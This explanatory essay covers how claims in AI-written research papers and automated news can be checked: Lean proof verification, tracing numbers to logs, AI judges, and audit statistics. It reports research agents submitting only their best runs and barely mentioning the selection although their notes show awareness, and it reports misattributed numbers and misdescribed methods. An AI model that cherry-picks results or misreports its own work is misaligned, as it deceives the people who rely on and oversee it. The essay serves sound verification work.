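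ScientistOne also made a serious mistake when it described the method in one paper as guided by a language model. The submitted code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. ScientistOne checks every claim in a draft before finishing the paper, but it missed this error.

Meng and colleagues also had an automated reviewer score the papers from 1 to 4 on several qualities. The five systems averaged between 2.5 and 3.1 for clarity, but only 1.1 to 2.3 for soundness. A reader who judged these papers by how well they read would overrate them.

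### Choosing the best run

A paper can mislead even if every number in it is real and correctly labelled. Suppose a training method scores 60% on average, and chance typically moves a single run about one point up or down. If an agent runs it 20 times and reports only the best result, the reported score will usually be nearly 62%, even though the method hasn't improved.

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, observed this kind of selection in InnovationEval, a test of whether agents can discover a new machine-learning technique. The agents tried to match the gains from a training method that humans had recently invented and the agents had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of those gains, after experiments that used thousands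 of dollars of computing.

An article by Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarises a longer report of the same name by Owen (2026). By their account, agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their working notes show that they knew what they were doing. When Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement was left.

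Tracing each number to its source would not expose this, because the number does come from the run the agent names. A reader would need a record of all the runs, including those the agent left out, and few systems provide one. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 working research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random starting values or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

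### Forty-nine out of fifty

The best agents are now extremely reliable on problems with a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field would take much longer. Many were variations on published work. One required the agent to find a paper about black holes in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and solve them numerically to get a single number.

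With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21. Each agent attempted each problem only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Without web access, Astra still solved 46, which suggests that it had memorised much of the relevant literature.

Several more of Astra's answers seemed wrong at first because the specialists' own solutions contained subtle mistakes. Chandra and colleagues found these when they went back to the specialists, and after the corrections Astra's answers were right. So when the best model and the answer key disagreed on these problems, the key was wrong more often than the model. Astra failed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. It required working backwards from a curve to an equation that would produce it.

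The weaker models made some mistakes that an expert would have spotted. On the black hole problem, for example, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

### Why the same model can do both

GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex software in both tests, got 98% of the physics calculations right but produced no follow-up studies that met a scientist's conditions. The difference isn't because physics is easier, since several of the studies in *Into the Unknown* were also in physics.

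One explanation, from *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), is that autonomous research becomes harder when it is slow or expensive to find out that an idea is wrong. A program that checks mathematical proofs can report an error within seconds. In the search for better battery materials, a computer calculation takes hours and measures only indirectly whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and then someone has to interpret the result.

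This is plausible for laboratory science, but it can't be the main reason for the failures in Into the Unknown. Those studies ran entirely on computers, and the agents had no time limit. Lee and colleagues also found no sign that an agent's longer runs produced better papers than its shorter ones.

In TheoPhysEval, someone else had already chosen the question and made sure it had an answer. Chandra and colleagues graded only the agent's final answer, which was one number or a short list, and not its explanation. An agent could change its approach several times without making that answer any less correct.

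A research paper, by contrast, is a long series of claims about what somebody did. The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' software could process contained an average of nearly 150 numerical claims each. If an agent shortens an experiment halfway through, it has to change every later sentence about that experiment, and there is no answer key for catching one it missed. The agent also has to decide what would count as a good test. About half of the studies in Into the Unknown addressed an open question, such as where a theory stops working, so the agent could not simply try to raise a score.

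Some of these problems look fixable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest inserting numbers into the paper directly from the result files, so that the model never retypes them. This would remove many misattributed numbers, if each placeholder in the text pointed to the right result.

Poor scientific judgement will be harder to fix. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave frontier agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference submissions, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers behind the original submissions firmly rejected both resulting papers. Among other failings, the agents misjudged what was worth publishing and did not abandon dead ends effectively. Lee and colleagues saw something similar when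 GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method had missed its targets but wrote the paper anyway. The paper reported the shortfall, so a reader could have trusted it, but would not have learned what the scientist wanted to know.

### How quickly the figures go out of date

*Into the Unknown* reports an overall pass rate of 16%, but that figure is an average across very different models, and the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic did better than their predecessors. GPT-6 Astra's result is much more relevant than the average to an operator choosing a system today.

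Newer models have appeared since these studies, and at least some have been tested on other benchmarks. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a November benchmark of end-to-end physics research, includes GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. But *Into the Unknown* tested neither of them, nor any Gemini model, and Meng and colleagues' audit covers only papers written with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Operators who switch to a newer model would have to repeat the comparison between papers and logs themselves to know whether its papers are more accurate.

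## Which claims can be checked without trusting the author?

The easier a claim is to check, the less it matters whether a person signed off on it. Anyone can confirm that 8,633 is divisible by 89 by doing the division, but no calculation can settle a stranger's claim that a councillor offered her a bribe in a car park. Most claims in news stories and scientific papers fall somewhere between these two.

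### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematical proofs come closest to being checkable without trusting the author. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs in a form that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from definitions, axioms and earlier results. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author can write the numbers as 2a and 2b and then show that their sum equals 2(a + b). The kernel would reject the proof if that equation were missing. It applies the same rules to every proof, so one written by a chatbot counts for as much as one written by a famous mathematician.

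Readers still have to check that a finished Lean proof contains no gaps or unexplained assumptions, because Lean lets authors mark a missing step with the word "sorry" or add assumptions of their own. Lean also has to process the whole file without an error, which can take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's AI-generated proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom Anthropic asked to look at it, describes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) how his own computer ran out of memory. He refused to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores, on which it ran successfully.

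The kernel can have faults too. In August 2026 Leonardo de Moura, one of Lean's creators, published an analysis of a soundness bug, a fault that could let a false proof through. But the same kernel checks every Lean proof, so many people have reason to look for its faults, while few will ever scrutinise a particular author.

### Is it the right theorem?

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement has the same meaning as the paper's wording. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as properly written, though it would reject any attempted proof.

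A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose an AI system sets out to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but its formal statement also requires the number to be less than 1. No number meets both conditions, so the statement is vacuously true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

How hard a statement is to check depends on its definitions, not on the length of its proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean because Mathlib, a library that human experts review, already defines the zeta function. According to News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities have full confidence in the AI-assisted proof by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic.

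The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, is much harder to state. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof, but its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. His view is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, but this evidence is weaker than a careful reading.

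In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Its models had spent an average of three hours on each result, and the papers named only "OpenAI" as the author, as the mathematician Benjamin Friedman notes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Buzzard writes that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw a Lean file beside a paper could easily assume it did.

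In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, while the six accompanying papers also claim that there are infinitely many. Readers can rely on Lean for the one space, but they have to check the argument that there are infinitely many.

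### Local smoothing and Yang–Mills

On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991 and which limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. They produced a Lean version of the proof the next day, according to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), and the company published both. A specialist who only wants to know whether the conjecture is true can compare the formal statement with Sogge's and use Lean to check the proof.

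OpenAI announced the result on 26 October together with a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. The physicist David Gross chaired the Yang–Mills committee. Its five members include Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description of the prize problem.

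The committee first had to find out what the proof was about. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing its definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Their 25 November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), reports that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

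The committee accepted the proof but criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier work behind it. Lean could not have found this fault, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it first. Software can search for similar publications, but somebody who knows the field has to judge how much the proof draws on each one.

### When the proof and the paper differ

A Lean file can prove a theorem even if the written proof beside it is wrong. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, a person has already translated the theorem faithfully into Lean, and the AI system only has to find any proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the system has to translate every definition and argument in a text without changing their meaning. An AI system can succeed at the first task with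 a different argument from the written one. The paper says this kind of mismatch between the written proof and the Lean proof affects OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that this problem is harder than predicting whether any given program will ever stop. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for all texts, but experts can still settle what a particular theorem means.

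Whether a mismatch matters depends on what the reader wants. De Moura told Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, that mistakes in stating a problem are serious, but that differences in how a proof is argued matter less if the result still stands. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the method would care a great deal, because the written method may not work. Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich, whose group found mismatches in papers by OpenAI, Axiom and others, has built HumanLean, a system that makes formal proofs easier to read. Human reviewers found no mismatches in a test on nine papers, a small number compared with OpenAI's 722.

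Formal checking can also correct papers that people wrote and signed. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, used AI agents under human supervision to formalise a published theorem in quantum complexity theory. The work took 63 days and 126,367 lines of code. It corrected some of the conditions and error bounds in the published proof and led to a stronger version of the main theorem.

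In practice, many mathematicians will take a Lean check on trust. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a theorem about quantum games that OpenAI's models have now proved in full. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumes the new proof is correct because there is "supposedly" a Lean version, but that he will need time to digest it. Friedman says his own belief in Lean-verified results is basically an appeal to authority. He is right about most readers, but Lean changes whose authority they rely on. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, so others would soon expose a false report from one person.

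### Tracing a number to its source

Most science cannot be proved in this way, but work done entirely on a computer can be rerun. To check a paper's main score, Meng and colleagues reran the submitted program and compared the result with the reported one, allowing for random variation. But some experiments take too much computing to rerun, and a paper may contain over a hundred other numbers that this check does not cover.

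A method that needs fewer resources is to trace each number to the files that the experiments produced. Most unsupported numbers in agents' papers are misattributed, so finding a number somewhere in the files isn't enough. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also tests whether the number belongs to the result the paper describes. It follows fixed rules and uses no language model.

1. Collect the claims. The checker extracts numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, along with the surrounding text. For a number in a table, it takes the row label, column heading and caption.
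2. Collect the evidence. It reads only result files and logs, and ignores the agent's notes and prose, because a number in a sentence is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. Match the value. A stored result matches if it rounds to the number in the paper, so 0.87487 matches 0.8749.
4. Score the context. The checker counts the words that the claim shares with the label of the stored result. It divides this count by the square root of the number of words in the claim times the number of different words in the claim and label together. The score has to reach 0.12.
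5. Compare decoys. It repeats the scoring with ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The real number has to score higher than all ten.

Suppose a claim has nine relevant words and shares four of them with a six-word label. Together they contain 11 different words, so the score is 4 divided by the square root of 9 × 11, or about 0.40. If a nine-word claim shares only one word with a five-word label, the score is about 0.09 and the match fails.

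One paper in the study reported a result of 0.1000. That number appeared 24 times in the agent's files, so a simple search would have accepted it. But the best match was a configuration setting with a context score of 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker did not certify the claim. The human reviewers agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

The decoys protect against coincidental matches. In a file with thousands of numbers, even an invented number may match one with a plausible label. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested deliberately wrong numbers, the context score alone accepted 18.9% of them, and adding the decoy comparison cut this to 1.3%.

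The checker certified 85 of the 211 results that people had labelled, and 78 of those 85 (92%) came from the source the paper claimed. It certifies only a minority of the numbers in a typical paper, about 23% in the part of the sample set aside for the final test.

An uncertified number isn't necessarily wrong. In that final test, people could trace 19 of the 31 uncertified results to the right source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked at 37 such misses from an earlier part of the sample. In 13, the checker had found the right result but the score fell just short, typically because the sentence contained several numbers. In the others, neighbouring results had labels that fitted equally well, or an unrelated entry scored higher. An operator who deleted every uncertified number would remove more good results than bad ones, so it makes more sense to send uncertified numbers to a person or a second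 tool.

If an agent made up a result and wrote it into a properly labelled file, the checker could still certify it. Rerunning the code would expose the fabrication.

### Keeping the evidence from the start

It is easier to record where each claim comes from during the work than to reconstruct it later. Meng and colleagues call their standard for this chain of evidence, and it sets a different requirement for each kind of claim:

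- A citation must refer to a real publication that supports what the paper says about it.
- A number must lead back to a recorded output.
- A description of the method must match the code.
- A conclusion must follow from claims that are themselves supported.

The ScientistOne system first writes an outline in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to a line in a log, a score file or a reference. Fixed rules check that each tagged item exists and that the main score is correct. A language model then looks for faults the rules cannot detect, such as contradictions and unfair comparisons. The system removes or weakens claims that fail and repeats the checks. It writes the paper only after this process. Another program then compares each claim with its evidence again, because rewording can introduce new errors.

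ScientistOne removes the tags from the finished paper, which makes the text easier to read but also removes the links an outsider would need to check it. An operator who wants readers to check the work should publish the tagged version alongside the paper.

Reviewers' scores are a poor measure of whether such checks are useful. In a test of AutoResearchClaw, removing verification raised the apparent acceptance rate, probably because verification cuts impressive but unsupported claims, and a reviewer who sees only the paper can't tell that those claims were false.

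### Tracing a news story

News stories can have chains of evidence too. If a story quotes a councillor, software can find the words in the transcript and link to that moment in the recording, where a listener can also catch transcription errors. But a quotation can match the recording exactly and still mislead. Suppose the councillor said, "I would support this if the state paid for it," and the story quotes only "I would support this." Readers who know that the state won't pay will take the councillor's position to be the opposite of what it is. The check therefore has to cover who spoke and the text around the quotation.

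A news story can misattribute a figure from a document, much as a research paper can. It might say that a town will spend $2.4 million on roads next year, when the budget gives that amount for last year. Searching the budget for "2.4 million" would find the figure but wouldn't reveal the error. A better check would compare the story's wording with the budget's row and column labels, as the research checker does.

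Some cameras can attach a digital signature to photographs. The camera computes a short code that changes if anyone alters the image, and signs that code with a secret key stored inside the device. Editing software can add its own signed record of each change. Anyone can then verify that the file came from a camera with a valid key and has not changed since, apart from the recorded edits.

A camera's signature on a photo doesn't show that the scene was real. A photographer can stage an event or photograph a screen. The camera can also have a fault. In 2025, a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III could sign an image that had not come from a genuine signed capture, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued. A missing signature isn't evidence of forgery, since most cameras don't sign their pictures.

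### What no record can settle

Every chain of evidence starts when a person or an instrument records something about the world. If a nurse in a drug trial invents blood pressure readings, the analysis will still run, and every number in the paper will trace correctly to the data file. A monitor that digitally signed its readings would make them harder to invent, but would not show which patient was wearing the cuff.

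When an AI agent runs experiments entirely in software, anyone with the code and a powerful enough computer can repeat the work from the beginning, so readers often don't have to take the original data on trust. A machine-written paper about such experiments may therefore require less trust than a survey signed by ten scientists. This advantage disappears if the agent analyses data that somebody else collected.

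A badly designed study can also pass every check of its data and code. Suppose researchers compare the exam results of pupils who chose to use an AI tutor with those of pupils who did not. The data are genuine, the code runs, and the tutor's users did better. But keen pupils may have been more likely to use the tutor, and they would have done well anyway. An outsider who understands study design can notice this without trusting the author, but only with an accurate description of how the pupils were chosen.

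A recording can show what a witness said, but not whether it was true. For the alleged bribe in the car park, a reporter could look for camera footage, phone records or a second witness. These might confirm that the councillor and the stranger were both there at 9 p.m. Unless somebody recorded the conversation, the bribery claim would still depend on the first witness's word.

### AI checking AI

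Language models can check claims that fixed rules cannot, such as whether a paragraph describes an experiment fairly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the rule-based checker on 129 results they had not used to tune any method. They gave the model the same evidence their human reviewers had. People had traced 94 of the results to the right source but could not trace the other 35.

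| Method | Supported results accepted (of 94) | Unsupported results accepted (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the number anywhere | 94 | 33 |
| Rule-based checker | 51 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 11 |
| Checker and Claude both accept | 51 | 1 |

Claude accepted almost all of the supported results but also nearly a third of the unsupported ones. The two methods made mostly different mistakes. Only one unsupported result got past both, compared with about two if their errors had been unrelated. The numbers are small, but they suggest that it is worth pairing a language model with a very different kind of check.

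Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models made highly similar errors even when different companies had built them. Those models are now old, and answering questions differs from reviewing papers, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a second company's model will catch what the first one missed.

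Different models can still disagree considerably as reviewers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge the integrity of 30 agent-written papers that GPT-6 Astra had already judged. Both models passed five and failed 17. Of the other eight, Claude alone passed seven and GPT-6 Astra alone passed one. Each model was far more consistent with itself than with the other, so asking one model to judge a paper four times mostly produces the same opinion. Nobody examined the disagreements to determine which model was right, and the two models also worked with different software.

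Claude was most lenient towards papers by Anthropic's own agents, although chance could explain the difference. Earlier research had found that language models can recognise and prefer their own writing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Song, which found that a different model can catch errors missed by a reviewer running on the same model as the writer, but that the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence. Replacing a strong checker with a weak one from another company may therefore let more errors through.

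A judge may also check only the most prominent claims. GPT-6 Astra rated the papers by Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly as those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the rule-based checker certified only 14% of Opus's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. Astra had judged each paper on only two or three criteria about tracing numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus reported its headline results correctly and was less careful with the rest, though they would need more human checks to be sure.

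Adding checkers can help much less when they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose three models each miss 10% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only about 1 error in 1,000. But if half of the errors each model misses are ones that all three miss, about 50 in 1,000 will get through, and adding a fourth model with the same weakness will hardly help. An operator can test for this overlap by planting known errors and counting how many get past every checker.

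## How could reliability be demonstrated?

Checking individual claims can stop particular errors, but it doesn't show how many still reach readers. To find that out, an operator has to audit published stories and count the mistakes. The number of stories it has to audit rises quickly as the errors it wants to rule out get rarer.

Suppose an outlet publishes 100 stories a day, or 36,500 a year, about council meetings and public records, and no person reads them before publication. Its operator wants to convince outsiders that very few contain serious errors.

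### Deciding what to count

The operator should write down its definitions before the audit starts, because errors are easy to explain away afterwards. An item could be one story as first published, including the headline and captions. An outside archive should keep that version so that nobody can quietly correct a story before the auditors reach it. An item contains an error if a recording, official minutes or another reliable source contradicts it, or if it omits something that reverses its meaning, such as a condition a councillor attached to her support.

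Auditors won't be able to check every claim, and they should report the uncheckable ones separately. If they can't check 60 of 3,000 stories and find no errors in the rest, the share with errors could be anywhere from zero to 2%.

A misspelt street name shouldn't count as much as a false accusation of theft. A Danish study of chest X-rays sorted missed findings by what a doctor would do about them, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). A newsroom could adapt its three classes:

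- Minor: an editor would fix the error without publishing a correction.
- Significant: an editor would publish a correction.
- Critical: an editor would take the story down immediately and contact anyone it might harm.

For minor and significant errors, a reasonable standard is the error rate of human reporters and editors on the same kind of story. The outlet would have to measure that rate itself, because Maier's 48% reflects what the people in a story considered wrong and isn't a usable target. Critical errors are too rare to measure this way, so the operator would do better to set a maximum rate. If one story in 1,000 had a critical error, this outlet would publish about 36 such stories a year, compared with roughly one every 2.7 years if the rate were one in 100,000.

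### How many clean stories are enough?

If each story has a probability p of containing a critical error, independently of the others, the probability that n randomly chosen stories are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The operator needs a sample so large that a system with an error rate of p would pass with a clean record only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

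| Error rate to rule out | Critical errors a year at that rate | Clean stories needed | Time to publish that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 365 | 299 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.5 | 2,995 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 | 29,956 | 10 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 299,572 | over 8 years |

If an audit of about 3,000 stories finds no errors, we can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The 95% means that if the rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, an audit of this size would find no errors at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that the claim is true.

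The rule of three, a quick version of the formula, gives the highest plausible error rate by dividing 3 by the number of items checked, provided none had errors. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 313 prompts would find no failures 73% of the time. Even 2,100 results without a failure only rule out rates above about 1 in 700.

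A track record is harder to establish for AI research systems because they produce far fewer items. If experts had examined all 166 FARS papers and found no serious errors, they could have concluded only that the rate of papers with serious errors would probably be below 1.8% in future.

Good systems can also fail the zero-error standard. An outlet with a true critical-error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the allowed maximum, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 stories with no critical errors. If the operator instead audits about 4,750 stories, it can find one critical error and still support the same claim, as long as it chooses this plan in advance.

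### Why very rare errors resist testing

At half an hour per story, checking 3,000 would take one auditor about 40 working weeks. Checking 300,000 would take more than 75 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found the same obstacle in a more extreme form at NASA. Aircraft software might need to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy of such a program would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it takes about three billion runs without a failure to show that a program fails less than once in a billion runs.

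Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than people use them. An AI newsroom may not qualify. It could write thousands of stories from old council recordings in a day, but somebody has to decide whether each story is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

An operator might estimate a very low error rate by multiplying two higher rates that are easier to measure. If the writing system makes a critical error in 1 story in 1,000, and a separate checker misses 1 such error in 100, then only 1 story in 100,000 should reach readers with a critical error. The operator could test both figures with a few thousand stories and a few hundred planted errors. But the estimate holds only if the checker catches the writing system's own errors at least as often as it catches planted ones.

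Butler and Finelli show how testing can make versions of a program seem independent when they are not. They imagine a program in three versions, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If two versions actually failed together once in 100,000 hours, over 300 times as often, engineers who tested the system for a year would still probably see no joint failure and might conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

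Adding a checker can still be worthwhile, but the operator can't use the multiplied figure as evidence. A claim of 1 in 100,000 would need a different kind of support, such as a rule that keeps the system away from subjects where critical errors are likely.

### When auditors miss errors

The figures in the table hold only if auditors find every critical error. If they find 80%, a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 looks to them like 1 in 1,250, and the operator needs about 3,750 stories with no critical error found instead of 3,000.

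The operator can estimate the auditors' detection rate by planting errors, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If auditors found 16 of 20 planted errors, their apparent detection rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. At 56%, they would need to check more than 5,300 stories in the audit.

### Errors that arrive together

An ordinary newspaper's mistakes are partly independent, because different people make them. An automated outlet is more prone to shared errors, in which one fault affects many stories. If the software misreads a new format for council minutes, every story that uses those minutes may be wrong on the same day.

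Statisticians measure how alike stories in the same batch are with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if they are no more alike than any others and 1 if the whole batch is always right or wrong together. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of stories audited from each batch. For batches of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. The audit of 3,000 stories would then need about 5,850, or 7,300 if the auditors also miss a fifth of the errors. These figures are approximate because the formula describes the uncertainty of an average, and very rare errors can cluster in less regular ways.

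The penalty grows with the number of stories auditors take from each batch, so the operator can avoid most of it by spreading the sample across more batches. If the outlet produces five batches of 20 stories a day and auditors check two from each, the factor falls to 1.05 and they need only about 3,150 stories in total. Collecting that many takes over ten months, but the longer audit also covers more kinds of news, including elections and holidays.

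An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors are spread out or clustered. With 100 stories a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean one bad story every ten days, or a batch of 20 bad stories every 200 days. An editor can correct a single story in minutes, but might need days to find and fix all 20. Auditors who check two stories from every batch would almost certainly notice a fault that ruined a whole batch.

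### Stopping when the numbers look good

An operator who checks the results every day may be tempted to stop at a favourable moment. Suppose the true rate of critical errors is 1 in 1,000, and the operator restarts the count whenever auditors find one, on the grounds that the problem has been fixed. Even if the fixes do nothing, the operator will eventually get about 3,000 clean stories in a row. On average this takes 19,000 stories, or a little over six months of output.

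Some methods let testers check the results as often as they like. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed one in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* for a slightly different question, which is how likely the next output is to fail in a way nobody has seen before. Developers can usually address known kinds of failure, so the unknown kinds are the main reason to keep testing.

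Auditors can estimate the chance that the next story will contain a new kind of error by dividing the number of kinds they have seen exactly once by the number of stories they have checked. I. J. Good published this classic estimate in 1953. If auditors had found six kinds of error only once each in 3,000 stories, the chance would be about 6 in 3,000, or 0.2%. An outlet publishing 100 stories a day could then expect a new kind of error every five days.

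Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the limit is low enough. On records of real sessions with coding agents, their limits were tighter than those from a simple correction of the older method. A newsroom could use their flexible definition of a new failure, in which an error counts as new if no existing safeguard would have dealt with it.

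### Auditing with software

Because human auditors are slow, the operator might have an AI checker audit every story. But a checker raises false alarms, and these can outnumber the real errors. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 stories contain an error, and that the checker flags 80% of faulty stories (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of sound ones (its specificity). It would flag 80 faulty stories and 198 of the 9,900 sound ones. The measured error rate would therefore be 2.8% instead of the true 1%, and 71% of the alarms would be false.

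Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978. Applied to error rates, it is:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the reported rate is 0.0278, so the calculation is 0.0078 divided by 0.78, which gives the correct rate, 1%. The operator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a group of stories that both people and the checker have judged.

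When errors are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the checker's estimated specificity. If the specificity were 97.2% instead of 98%, the checker would flag 2.8% of stories from an outlet with no errors. To measure a specificity of 98% to within half a percentage point, people would have to check about 3,000 sound stories, as many as in the original audit. In one of Lee, Zeng and colleagues' examples, about 200 calibration items give a range ten percentage points wide, which may be enough to compare chatbots but is too wide to measure an error rate of 1%.

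It takes less work to have people examine only the stories that the checker flags. They would look at 278 stories instead of 10,000 and confirm 80 errors. If the checker catches 80% of planted errors, the operator can estimate that there were about 100 real errors in all. The reviewers remove the false alarms, so the estimate no longer depends on the checker's specificity, but it still depends on whether the planted errors resemble the real ones.

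### The verdict depends on the judge

The same 30 machine-written papers would have had a pass rate of 40% or 20%, depending on which of the two AI judges an operator used. The judges agreed more on how the models ranked. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that both found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's models, more in papers by Anthropic's, and the most in papers by models whose weights anyone can download. Thirty papers are too few to show that rankings generally stay the same when the judge changes, but the results suggest that comparisons are more trustworthy than absolute scores.

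Human judges also differ. In *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (2022), Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues asked seven staff members at a Turkish hospital laboratory to review 328 blood test reports. Software would have released 255 of them automatically. The strictest reviewer would have held back 45 of those 255, and the most lenient only six. The software would therefore have been wrong in 18% or 2% of its releases, depending on which of these two reviewers sets the standard.

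An outlet should name its judges before the audit and have at least two people check each story separately. It should publish how often they disagreed, even if a third person settles the disagreements.

### Comparing people and machines fairly

To show that unreviewed stories are at least as good as edited ones, the operator has to compare the two on the same assignments. Otherwise the AI may look better only because it gets easier stories.

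The operator could choose council meetings at random and have each covered twice, once by a reporter and editor and once by the AI system. Both should be free to use their normal methods. A reporter who attends the meeting may learn something that isn't in the recording, and limiting both to the transcript would remove that advantage. Someone with no other role in the trial then puts every story into the same layout and removes bylines and AI labels. Each auditor checks a random mixture of stories but never both stories about the same meeting.

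Auditors may still recognise a machine's style. To test for this, they can record a guess about whether a person or a machine wrote each story. If they are right much more than half the time, the comparison wasn't really blind. The operator could reduce this problem by giving some auditors only a list of each story's factual claims. Those auditors couldn't judge omissions or slant, so others would still need the full story.

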